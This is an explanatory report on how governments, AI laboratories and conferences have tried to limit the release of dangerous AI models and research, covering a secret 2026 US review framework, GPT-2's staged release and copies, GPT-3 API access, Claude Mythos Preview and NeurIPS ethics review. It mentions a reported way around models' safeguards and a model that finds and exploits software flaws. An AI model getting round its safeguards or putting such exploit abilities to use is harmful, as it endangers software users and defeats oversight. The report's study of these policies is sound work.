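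The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A company could ask whether a model in development was covered. If it was, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the company and the government would choose together. This was meant to let banks, hospitals or power grid operators fix their software before attackers had an equally good model.

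The order explicitly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as voluntary oversight without licensing, and notes that it could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part. The disclaimer limits only what the order itself authorises, so the president kept any powers he had under other laws.

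He used one of them ten days later, in the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June to say that a letter imposing export controls was coming. Amodei read the letter, realised that the models would have to go offline and called back, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

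DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers, not only foreign ones. The company's engineers then spent nearly three weeks in Washington making changes until the NSA and other agencies were satisfied. Meanwhile, cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness.

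In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The company agreed to offer the model only to customers the administration had approved. It called this a temporary step that shouldn't become the usual practice, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had an obvious reason to cooperate with a voluntary process.

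### A framework nobody may read

The White House announced that it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose the contents. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the framework said it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, models have to stay in highly secure systems, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.

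The framework leaves out open models, as the 2025 weights rule did, and doesn't restrict them after release. The government therefore asks to see only models that their makers guard, even though anyone can copy the open ones. It has little choice but to leave out Chinese models. One lobbyist told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework was never the right tool for models such as Kimi K3, and another source said that it depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

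Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products without legislation authorising it to do so. A week later, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported their complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. They said secrecy favoured the largest companies because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings.

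The government's first release in the lawsuit was 132 pages long. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, got a copy and found almost all of it redacted, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, recounts. On 30 October officials refused to release a further 30 records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them from the government's own index:

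| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

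The first ground, the national security exemption, matters most here because an agency can use it only for information that officials have properly classified. If the claim is valid, the government has classified its framework for reviewing AI models, but not the research that produced the models. The ordinary classification rules allow this because the government wrote the framework itself. The public evidence doesn't show whether the seven pages contain details that would help an attacker or mainly terms that any regulated company would expect to see.

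### Reviewing models and classifying research

The review may be less voluntary than the order suggests. In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In December VandeHei reported in Axios that officials had already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, although nothing in the order gives them the power to reject a model. Companies presumably obey because they remember the letter to Anthropic and because many want government contracts. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

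VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had themselves all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. But a company that wants clear limits may still object to rules that the public can't read and officials can change without notice.

A licensing system for models would still differ greatly from classifying research. Suppose the company uses its new training method to build a model and submits the model for review. Officials might ask it to fix the safeguards or to sell access only to certain customers. The order covers only models, so the company could still publish the method, and so could a professor who had found the same method, without asking anyone. Under a law like the Atomic Energy Act, both might have to keep it secret. A review is also meant to last at most 30 days, while officials commonly classify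 information for ten years and sometimes for 25.

The review could still make some AI research secret as a side effect. If officials find a model dangerous, they might explain the reasons only to employees with security clearances, who couldn't publish the explanation. The more safety testing the government does in secret, the more knowledge about AI will meet the legal conditions for classification, because the government will have produced it. The clearances the NSA has considered for AI cryptography research would go further by covering the research itself.

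### China's controls

China's government has fewer legal obstacles. Its Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, lists science and technology among the subjects officials can classify. Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating freedom of speech, so a researcher there has no real equivalent of the American legal argument against prior restraint.

China also controls exports of AI knowledge. In August 2020 its commerce and science ministries added several AI technologies to their list of restricted exports, including some speech technology and systems that recommend content by analysing users' data. Companies need a licence to transfer these abroad. Many people thought the change was meant to give Beijing a say in the sale of TikTok, which the Trump administration was then demanding. Under separate rules from 2021, companies that learn of security flaws in their products must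 tell the government within two days. The rules also restrict researchers' freedom to publish a flaw before the maker has fixed it, or to give unpublished details to foreigners other than the maker.

Officials sometimes pressure the researchers themselves. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports.

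These powers haven't stopped companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot from releasing strong open-weight models. Beijing seems to see an advantage in the rest of the world building on Chinese models, but it could restrict these releases with far fewer legal obstacles than Washington would face.

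## What happened when AI laboratories held back a model?

AI laboratories have sometimes held back a model without any official asking them to. The best-documented case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four steps during 2019. Two students published a comparable model before OpenAI had finished the release, and critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI kept much tighter control of the next model, GPT-3, partly because it cost much more to copy.

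### The Malicious Use report

A year before GPT-2, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that criminals, terrorists and governments would soon find harmful uses for AI. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford, and its 26 authors included academics and OpenAI staff. They considered attacks that might become practical within about five years, such as phishing emails that a machine tailors to each victim, swarms of small drones and automated propaganda.

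*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asked researchers to let possible misuse influence what they studied, and to contact the people concerned when they foresaw a harmful use. It also recommended borrowing methods from fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.

They were more tentative about publication. They suggested exploring whether researchers in sensitive areas should assess the risks before publishing, or whether access to some systems should go through a central licensing scheme. In a passage Shevlane quotes, they asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a result for security reasons, but they left the question open. They expected any such limit to be hard to maintain, because other people often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks.

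Soon afterwards, OpenAI adopted a charter in which it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. According to Shevlane, no other prominent laboratory was saying this publicly at the time.

### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 was a transformer that learned by predicting the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Its largest version had 1.5 billion learned numbers, more than ten times as many as the first GPT. To write an article, a program gives the model an opening, adds one of the words the model rates as likely to come next, and repeats. In OpenAI's best-known example, the opening described English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the model continued with a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. The model was less reliable than that example suggests. It wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects such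 as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI's staff started to worry while trying out the model in 2018. A senior employee told Shevlane that people had advised against releasing it before that November's American elections. A month or two later, the employee generated fake news about Theresa May on a laptop in an airport and was startled by how good the model had become.

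OpenAI's staff weren't sure that GPT-2 was dangerous, but they expected later models to be, and they wanted the field to practise careful release before it mattered. They also wanted to move first, because they assumed Google would release its own work in the usual way. In January 2019 a Google blog post had listed writing realistic long articles among the "exciting potential applications" of a related design.

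On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper, the smallest version of its language model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists fake news, impersonation, abusive social media posts, spam and phishing as possible misuses. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that few would publish a copy at first and that everyone would have more time to discuss the consequences.

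In May OpenAI released a larger model and began to call its approach a staged release.

| Released in 2019 | Learned numbers | Credibility of the model's text, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | 124 million | No score reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. (OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.) OpenAI cited the closeness of the last two scores as a reason for releasing the largest model. In an earlier Cornell test, where a person had picked out some of the better samples, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

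Cornell and three other institutions studied the larger models before their release, under a legal agreement with OpenAI. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the models, the University of Oregon studied bias in them, and the University of Texas at Austin studied ways to detect their output.

### Grover

In late May 2019 a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, announced Grover, a model the same size as the largest GPT-2. The team had trained it on news articles, so a user could specify a headline and a website and get a matching story. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019) reports that two weeks of training cost $25,000 and collecting the data cost $10,000. The team asked paid participants to rate how trustworthy articles seemed on a scale from 1 to 3. Articles from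 propaganda websites averaged 2.19, and Grover's rewritten versions averaged 2.42.

The team argued that it would be more dangerous to keep such models secret, because Grover was also the best tool for detecting what Grover had written. Programs that generate text usually avoid very unlikely words, since these tend to produce nonsense. Suppose a program chooses only from the likeliest words, those that together have a 96% chance of coming next. If a human writer's words each have a 96% chance of falling in that group, then

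chance that n human words all fall in the group = 0.96ⁿ

The chance that a person would write 100 words without a single surprising one is about 1.7%, so a long passage with none probably came from a machine. Grover could detect this pattern better than other models because it ranked likely words similarly to the model that wrote the text. It distinguished machine-written articles from human ones 92% of the time, but accuracy fell below 81% when the detector was smaller than the model that wrote the text.

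Detecting machine-written text was harder in practice. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the release, describes an OpenAI detector that was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2. If a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 social media posts, a detector that was wrong 5% of the time about both human and machine posts would catch 95 of the machine's posts and wrongly flag 495 by people. OpenAI thought a working system might need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The Middlebury researchers also found that further training GPT-2 on extremist writing made Grover much worse at detecting its output.

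The Grover team at first withheld its largest text-writing models from the public, as OpenAI had done, but it gave them to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching their names on Google. The team also published its training code, which OpenAI hadn't done.

### Connor Leahy changes his mind

In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the project had taken about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him free computing power, which he later valued at about $43,000. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

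OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, and two of the paper's authors spoke to Leahy within a day. They told him more about possible misuse, including Russian disinformation, but he still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, argued that releasing this model would do little harm, but that laboratories needed a habit of waiting when somebody had safety concerns. Future models, the researcher thought, might be dangerous. Leahy agreed and did not release the model.

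The model turned out to be a poor copy. Researchers often measure a language model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log of the probability given to each correct next word)

A model that was always choosing between 20 equally likely words would have a perplexity of 20, so lower is better. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (2019), Leahy reported these scores on three standard tests:

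| Test | OpenAI's largest GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

He doubted his model wrote text even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. But he thought someone might save computing time by starting from his model, and that publishing it would undermine his argument. His decision to withhold it therefore prevented little or no misuse, but it shows that a conversation could persuade someone with no obligation to OpenAI.

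### The Brown students

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the second-largest version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, put a full-size copy of GPT-2 online. They had never built a language model before, and they started from Grover's published code. Their model generally scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 but better than the second-largest. It was the first general-purpose model of roughly that quality that the public could download.

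In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of one training run at about $50,000. The students trained ten models with slightly different methods, so the whole project used $500,000 of computing, which Google again provided for free. The first model was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that somebody patient could probably do it for less than $10,000.

The students argued that delaying a model's release works only if the model is hard to copy, and that they had shown GPT-2 wasn't. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get access. They emailed some of the paper's authors technical questions but received no answer, and they didn't consult OpenAI's policy team before publishing. Their collection of training text also became popular. In 2023 people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset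 created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2, with controls for the style and subject of its text. Critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to a propagandist, and CTRL partly solved that problem. The Grover team published its largest model the same month, arguing that similar ones were already available. OpenAI was now withholding something anyone could get elsewhere, and an employee admitted to Shevlane that this contributed to the full release of GPT-2 in November.

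### Why OpenAI needed other laboratories

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Suppose there were six, and each was 90% likely to keep its copy private. If they decided independently, the chance that all six would do so was

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

These odds are illustrative, but they show that general goodwill wasn't enough, because one group that thinks the danger is exaggerated can decide the matter for everyone.

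Shevlane gives several reasons why machine learning was badly suited to holding back models. The work is spread over hundreds of organisations. One major conference in 2020 accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations, and over half the papers came entirely from universities, whose managers have little power to stop a professor from publishing. Progress also comes in small steps, so most of the methods needed to copy a new model have already been published. Finally, OpenAI's description of GPT-2 as dangerous made the danger a good subject for other researchers' papers.

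Companies that rented out computers had their own reasons to help. Google wanted people to train large models on the chips it had designed, because anyone who later built on their code would find it easiest to rent the same chips. Gokaslan said Google was happy to support the Brown project but asked the students to release the model quietly, because Leahy's had attracted too much attention. Nvidia, which sells competing chips, published code for training a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 but did not release the weights.

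Hugging Face, which normally favoured open release, also said it would not publish a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 did the same, although it thought OpenAI had exaggerated the risk of fake news. Google and Microsoft later withheld some language models or parts of them. Shevlane thinks companies were better at withholding models than universities were because companies review papers before publication, can order employees to wait, and have lawyers and press officers who worry about bad publicity. An OpenAI employee said that Nvidia had kept its weights private because it was worried about bad publicity.

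Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. People who wanted to misuse a model like the largest GPT-2 had to wait roughly four to seven months to download one. The companies' cooperation suggests that a laboratory can influence its competitors without a formal agreement, but students and academics, whom OpenAI could not fire or embarrass commercially, ended the delay.

### Publicity, access and pointless delay

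The day after OpenAI announced its decision to hold back GPT-2, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that most of the reaction from language researchers was negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get into the news. In tweets that Packt Hub collected, Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, saying the company got credit for good work, prevented others from checking it, and could talk about saving the world. Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing science.

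It didn't help that OpenAI had briefed journalists before other scientists, or that it was changing from a pure non-profit into a company that could raise money from investors. Shevlane points out that any laboratory that calls its model dangerously capable is also calling it an impressive achievement, so rivals will hear a boast even if the warning is sincere.

OpenAI's staff wanted attention. They told Shevlane that the decision to hold back GPT-2 was partly symbolic and that they hoped to start a debate about publishing. Discussions inside the company suggest that their worry was real and not invented to impress investors. But the attention also made GPT-2 more attractive to copy. Leahy said that calling the model off-limits had made copying it seem much cooler.

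The complaint about access was more serious. Academics normally test a model themselves to learn what it can do, but most had to wait for the public releases. Zellers said OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights or any control over how it selected words. The group needed the weights and that control to study detection, so it built Grover, and the Brown students then built their copy from Grover's code. By limiting academics' access, OpenAI therefore helped to produce the public copy it was trying to delay.

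In reply, OpenAI could point to its four partners and to the large collection of text generated by GPT-2 that it had published for detection research. An employee argued that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how someone might use the model to destabilise a government in East Africa, so OpenAI also consulted disinformation experts and social scientists. This consultation was sensible, but four partnerships were very few for a field of this size, and in April OpenAI's own policy team worried that it had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions.

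Other critics thought the delay was useless. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 17.48 on a standard test of Wikipedia text, compared with the previous record of 18.3, and one researcher joked that a difference of 0.8 was apparently what made a model dangerous. A professor at New York University said one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two, but a good public copy took about six months to appear, even with help from Google.

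OpenAI argued that a delay would give researchers time to study the risks and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read, though it had never claimed that it could stop people from copying the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce, even in the days of Photoshop. OpenAI made some use of the time, but it's hard to show that the public became any more sceptical in nine months.

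### The search for misuse

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three groups: people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded organisations such as intelligence agencies. The researchers found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly soon after the press coverage in February, but those people seemed to know little about machine learning. Some talked about using it for spam and phishing, but the researchers found no sign that anybody was writing the code.

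The Middlebury researchers showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They trained copies of it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and each copy produced propaganda that broadly matched the ideology of its training texts. But someone still had to check the output, since the model couldn't reliably write convincing messages. A propagandist who had to read and discard many bad samples might not save much time.

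In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is reasonable evidence about amateurs on public forums, but weak evidence about professionals. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't monitor intelligence agencies well, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. For most of the period, attackers also had only the smaller models. The lack of evidence might mean that the fears were exaggerated, that the delay had helped, or that misuse occurred where nobody was looking.

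### GPT-2 in hindsight

GPT-2 was weak by today's standards. Its text drifted off topic after a page or so and often contradicted itself, and it couldn't reliably follow instructions. People now use far better language models to write spam, phishing messages and propaganda. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) described how anyone could use eight rented chips to train the smallest version from scratch, the only version OpenAI had been willing to release five years earlier.

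Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him citing the finance saying that a market can stay irrational longer than an investor can stay solvent. His point was that someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing badly wrong.

A laboratory that mistakenly warns about a fairly harmless model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, may find it harder to get people to listen next time. But nobody could have known in February 2019 exactly what people would do with GPT-2, and releasing the small model first was an easy way to find out. OpenAI did the same in 2021 with CLIP, a model for classifying images, and learned that people were using it to steer programs that generate pictures. An employee told Shevlane that this use had not been high on the company's list.

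### GPT-3 and structured access

GPT-3 was a much larger model of similar design. OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020 and announced in June that customers would be able to use it through an API. This is an example of structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled service without getting its weights. OpenAI could scan the text going into and out of the model, approve developers before they built products, forbid particular uses and cut off anyone who broke the rules.

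With GPT-2, OpenAI could only decide whether to release each model, and it couldn't take one back. Through the GPT-3 API, it could allow a writing assistant, refuse a spam generator, and tighten the rules when it discovered a new problem. The API was also OpenAI's first commercial product. Outside researchers could study GPT-3 more easily than the unreleased versions of GPT-2, but they could not inspect its weights.

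A service like this controls misuse only while people can't get an equally good model somewhere else, which is why the cost of training mattered so much. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion learned numbers on about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these together and then by six, as with Llama 3.1 405B, gives the approximate number of calculations:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³

Training GPT-2 had taken about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, and GPT-3 needed roughly 125 times as many. At the Brown students' price of $50,000 for GPT-2, one attempt at GPT-3 would have cost more than $6 million. This estimate is rough because hardware and methods were improving, but it is far more than Google was likely to give two students.

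High training costs also give a laboratory more influence over how people use its model. Researchers at Salesforce estimated that GPT-2 had cost $250,000 to train, considerably more than others thought. They estimated that adapting BERT, a finished model, to a new task cost about $3, and concluded that developers have little control over what others do with a model after release. An OpenAI employee drew the opposite lesson and argued that if training costs millions and adapting the model costs almost nothing, a laboratory that publishes the weights gives up its one real chance to influence their use.

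Leahy had been persuaded to keep his GPT-2 private, but in July 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3. In early 2022 they released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. That July, an international group of researchers released BLOOM, which they had trained on a French public supercomputer. It was the first model of GPT-3's size whose weights anyone could download, and it came out more than two years after GPT-3, compared with a gap of six months for GPT-2.

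Cost can't protect a model forever, as the $20 copy of the smallest GPT-2 shows, and it offers no protection if somebody leaks the weights. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Claude Mythos Preview

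In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could do much more damage than GPT-2. It was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Clark, another founder, had each helped write both the Malicious Use report and the GPT-2 announcement.

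Anthropic didn't put the model on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several security companies, and to dozens of other organisations that maintain important software. They were supposed to use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers had a model as capable.

This gave the delay a more definite purpose than the one for GPT-2. A programmer can fix a flaw in a web browser in days, and the fix is still useful after rivals build comparable models, whereas nobody could have made the public less prone to believing fake news in nine months. Anthropic also had stronger reasons for restraint, because it could point to real flaws in widely used programs, while OpenAI had mostly been guessing about what propagandists might do. The drawback was that Anthropic chose who got help first,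 and a small software company outside the programme had to wait.

Mythos Preview's lead over rival models was short. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that it was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company's network. Within about a month, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale to the public, could sometimes do the same. By June, Anthropic had customers for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

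Open-weight models probably took longer. If Epoch AI's general estimates of a four-to-ten-month gap also hold for hacking, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August 2026 and February 2027.

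## What did conferences and professional bodies do about harmful research?

OpenAI could not make students and academics wait before copying GPT-2. Conferences seemed to have more influence over them, because a career in machine learning depends on accepted papers. From 2020, several conferences asked authors to discuss the harm their work might do, and had ethics reviewers look at papers that worried the ordinary reviewers. The conferences rejected only a handful of papers on ethical grounds, and the organisers soon said that rejecting papers wasn't the purpose of the ethics review.

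### The 2018 proposal

The idea came from a group at the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. In *It's Time to Do Something*, a proposal first posted in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that researchers promoted the benefits of their work and almost never mentioned the harm. They wanted reviewers to require every paper and grant application to discuss all "reasonable" effects on society, good and bad, and support its claims. As a first test of what was reasonable, they suggested that researchers address any relevant harm the press had covered widely. A paper on a new method for generating video, for example, would have to discuss the method's possible effects on democracy and privacy.

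They expected authors to object that nobody can foresee every use of an invention, and answered that authors already predict their work's benefits and could put the same effort into predicting its harms. They also expected some authors to copy stock phrases from one paper to the next, but thought even this would be better than not discussing harms at all.

Under the proposal, conferences would publish finished research even if it seemed likely to do more harm than good. Reviewers would be very critical of grant applications for such projects, on the grounds that taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for research that hurts them. Universities would also count a habit of choosing harmful projects against a researcher who wanted a job or a promotion, as they do with plagiarism.

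According to Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Jack Clark of OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought researchers should withhold papers in rare cases. Scharre said one reason to withhold a paper might be that a harmful finding was hard to discover but easy to reproduce.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

The organisers of NeurIPS took up the proposal after complaints about their 2019 conference. One accepted paper described a program that drew a person's face from a recording of their voice. Another described one that predicted whether a news photograph came from a left-leaning or right-leaning publication. Critics attacked both papers on Twitter. One of the 2020 organisers told Shevlane that the previous committee had passed the problem on to them.

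For the 2020 conference, authors had to add a section on the positive and negative broader impacts of their work. The section didn't count towards the usual eight-page limit, and authors could write that it was not applicable if their paper was very theoretical. A bad statement would not get a paper rejected, but a good one could help a paper that raised ethical concerns.

Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics review. According to the organisers, quoted in the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021), they recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who looked at a flagged paper only if its technical reviews were strong. Thirteen papers qualified, and NeurIPS rejected four of them. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) describes the 2020 rules differently, as not allowing rejection on ethical grounds alone, so ethics may not have been the only reason for those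 four rejections.

Conferences on language processing introduced similar checks. EMNLP planned to start rejecting papers on ethical grounds in 2020, as Quartz's *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics* reported. The field had recently argued over a paper by Microsoft and Beihang University on generating fake comments for news stories. At NAACL in 2021, reviewers sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers to the ethics committee. The organisers accepted seven papers conditionally, mostly requiring the authors to explain how they had treated human subjects or collected data. Six met the conditions and one did not get in, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021).

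### What the authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the broader impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS published in 2020. The average statement was 169 words long. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, including a quarter of theory papers but only 2% of applications papers.

The researchers also counted words and found that synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. "Strength" and its synonyms were about twice as common as "limitation" and its synonyms. Word counts are a crude measure, since a sentence can contain "negative" and still be reassuring, but they suggest authors preferred to write about benefits even when the conference had asked for both.

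Some authors took the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Other authors resented the task. In a 2020 survey that Shevlane quotes, one researcher said, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said they weren't qualified to predict effects on society. Some supporters said the exercise had at least made them think.

### Flagging papers

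In 2021 the organisers recruited far more ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, including those that would be rejected on technical grounds. The table gives the figures for the main part of the conference.

| Year | Ethics reviewers | Submissions | Flagged for ethics review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 105 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) |
| 2022 | 128 | 10,411 | 362 (3.5%) |
| 2023 | 396 | 12,345 | 395 (3.2%) |

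The 2021 figures come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), and the paper counts for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023). Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) had earlier counted 419 flagged papers for 2022 in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*.

Very few of these papers had serious problems. In 2021 the organisers accepted eight on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight were eventually accepted in full. They rejected one because there wasn't time to make the necessary changes. A separate track for new datasets had more problems for its size. In 2022 the ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31 dataset papers, and in four of these the problems were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

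Whether a paper got flagged depended heavily on who happened to review it. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees as an experiment. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been

23 × 22 ÷ 882 ≈ 0.6 papers

The two committees agreed on which papers to flag more often than chance would predict, but when one flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about one time in eight. Some reviewers flagged papers because they thought the results were badly presented. Reviewers also missed papers on surveillance, which the organisers found late in the process by searching for keywords.

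The ethics reviewers didn't agree much either. When two of them read the same paper, both found no ethical problem in about 35% of cases, and only one found a problem in about another 26%. Bengio and colleagues thought better guidance would help. It might, though ethicists disagree about many of these questions too.

### Why the rule had little force

Shevlane thinks the main weakness was that reviewers had to judge one paper at a time. Most NeurIPS papers improve a general method, and any harm comes years later, when other people combine many methods. Backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a neural network's weights, became widely known through a 1986 paper. It is now part of almost every AI system, but it needed other techniques and much faster computers before it mattered, so an impact statement written in 1986 would have contained little useful information.

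The same problem made it hard to write about the largest risks. One paper submitted to the ICLR conference said that its work was relevant to building artificial general intelligence, which might escape human control. A reviewer complained that this lacked nuance and asked for a discussion of the paper's own implications. The revised paper instead stated that its authors could foresee no negative social impact. Yet 36% of language researchers in a 2022 survey that Shevlane cites thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war.

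Authors also had good reason to be bland, because a reviewer who disliked their opinions might mark the paper down. An academic who works on training algorithms told Shevlane that people in his field wrote about saving energy because it was uncontroversial, not because they had weighed the pros and cons. Researchers at companies also had to worry about journalists, and several people told Shevlane that lawyers and press officers would check what these researchers wrote.

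Even a candid author usually could not know who would use a published method, and could not order anyone to stop using it. OpenAI could monitor how its customers used GPT-3 and cut them off, but the conference could only ask authors to imagine the uses of their work and perhaps add a warning, which a company building a product was free to ignore.

The only remaining option was to reject papers, which was too drastic to do often. If a conference rejected the papers that contributed most to dangerous abilities, it would have to reject many of its best ones. For example, NeurIPS gave a Best Paper award to the GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI had delayed partly because it feared speeding up the development of more powerful models.

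Ethics reviewers concentrated on problems that authors could fix by rewriting. A 2021 paper showed how to identify people from the way they play chess, and implied that the method could work on other behaviour, such as writing. The NeurIPS organisers asked for more discussion of the risks. They accepted the paper after the authors added a section arguing that chess was a harmless setting in which to study such methods before somebody developed them for riskier uses. In another case, researchers had used brain scans from monkeys to improve a vision system. The ethics reviewers asked how the researchers had treated the monkeys, which was a fair question but unrelated to how people might use the system.

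### Reflection as the aim

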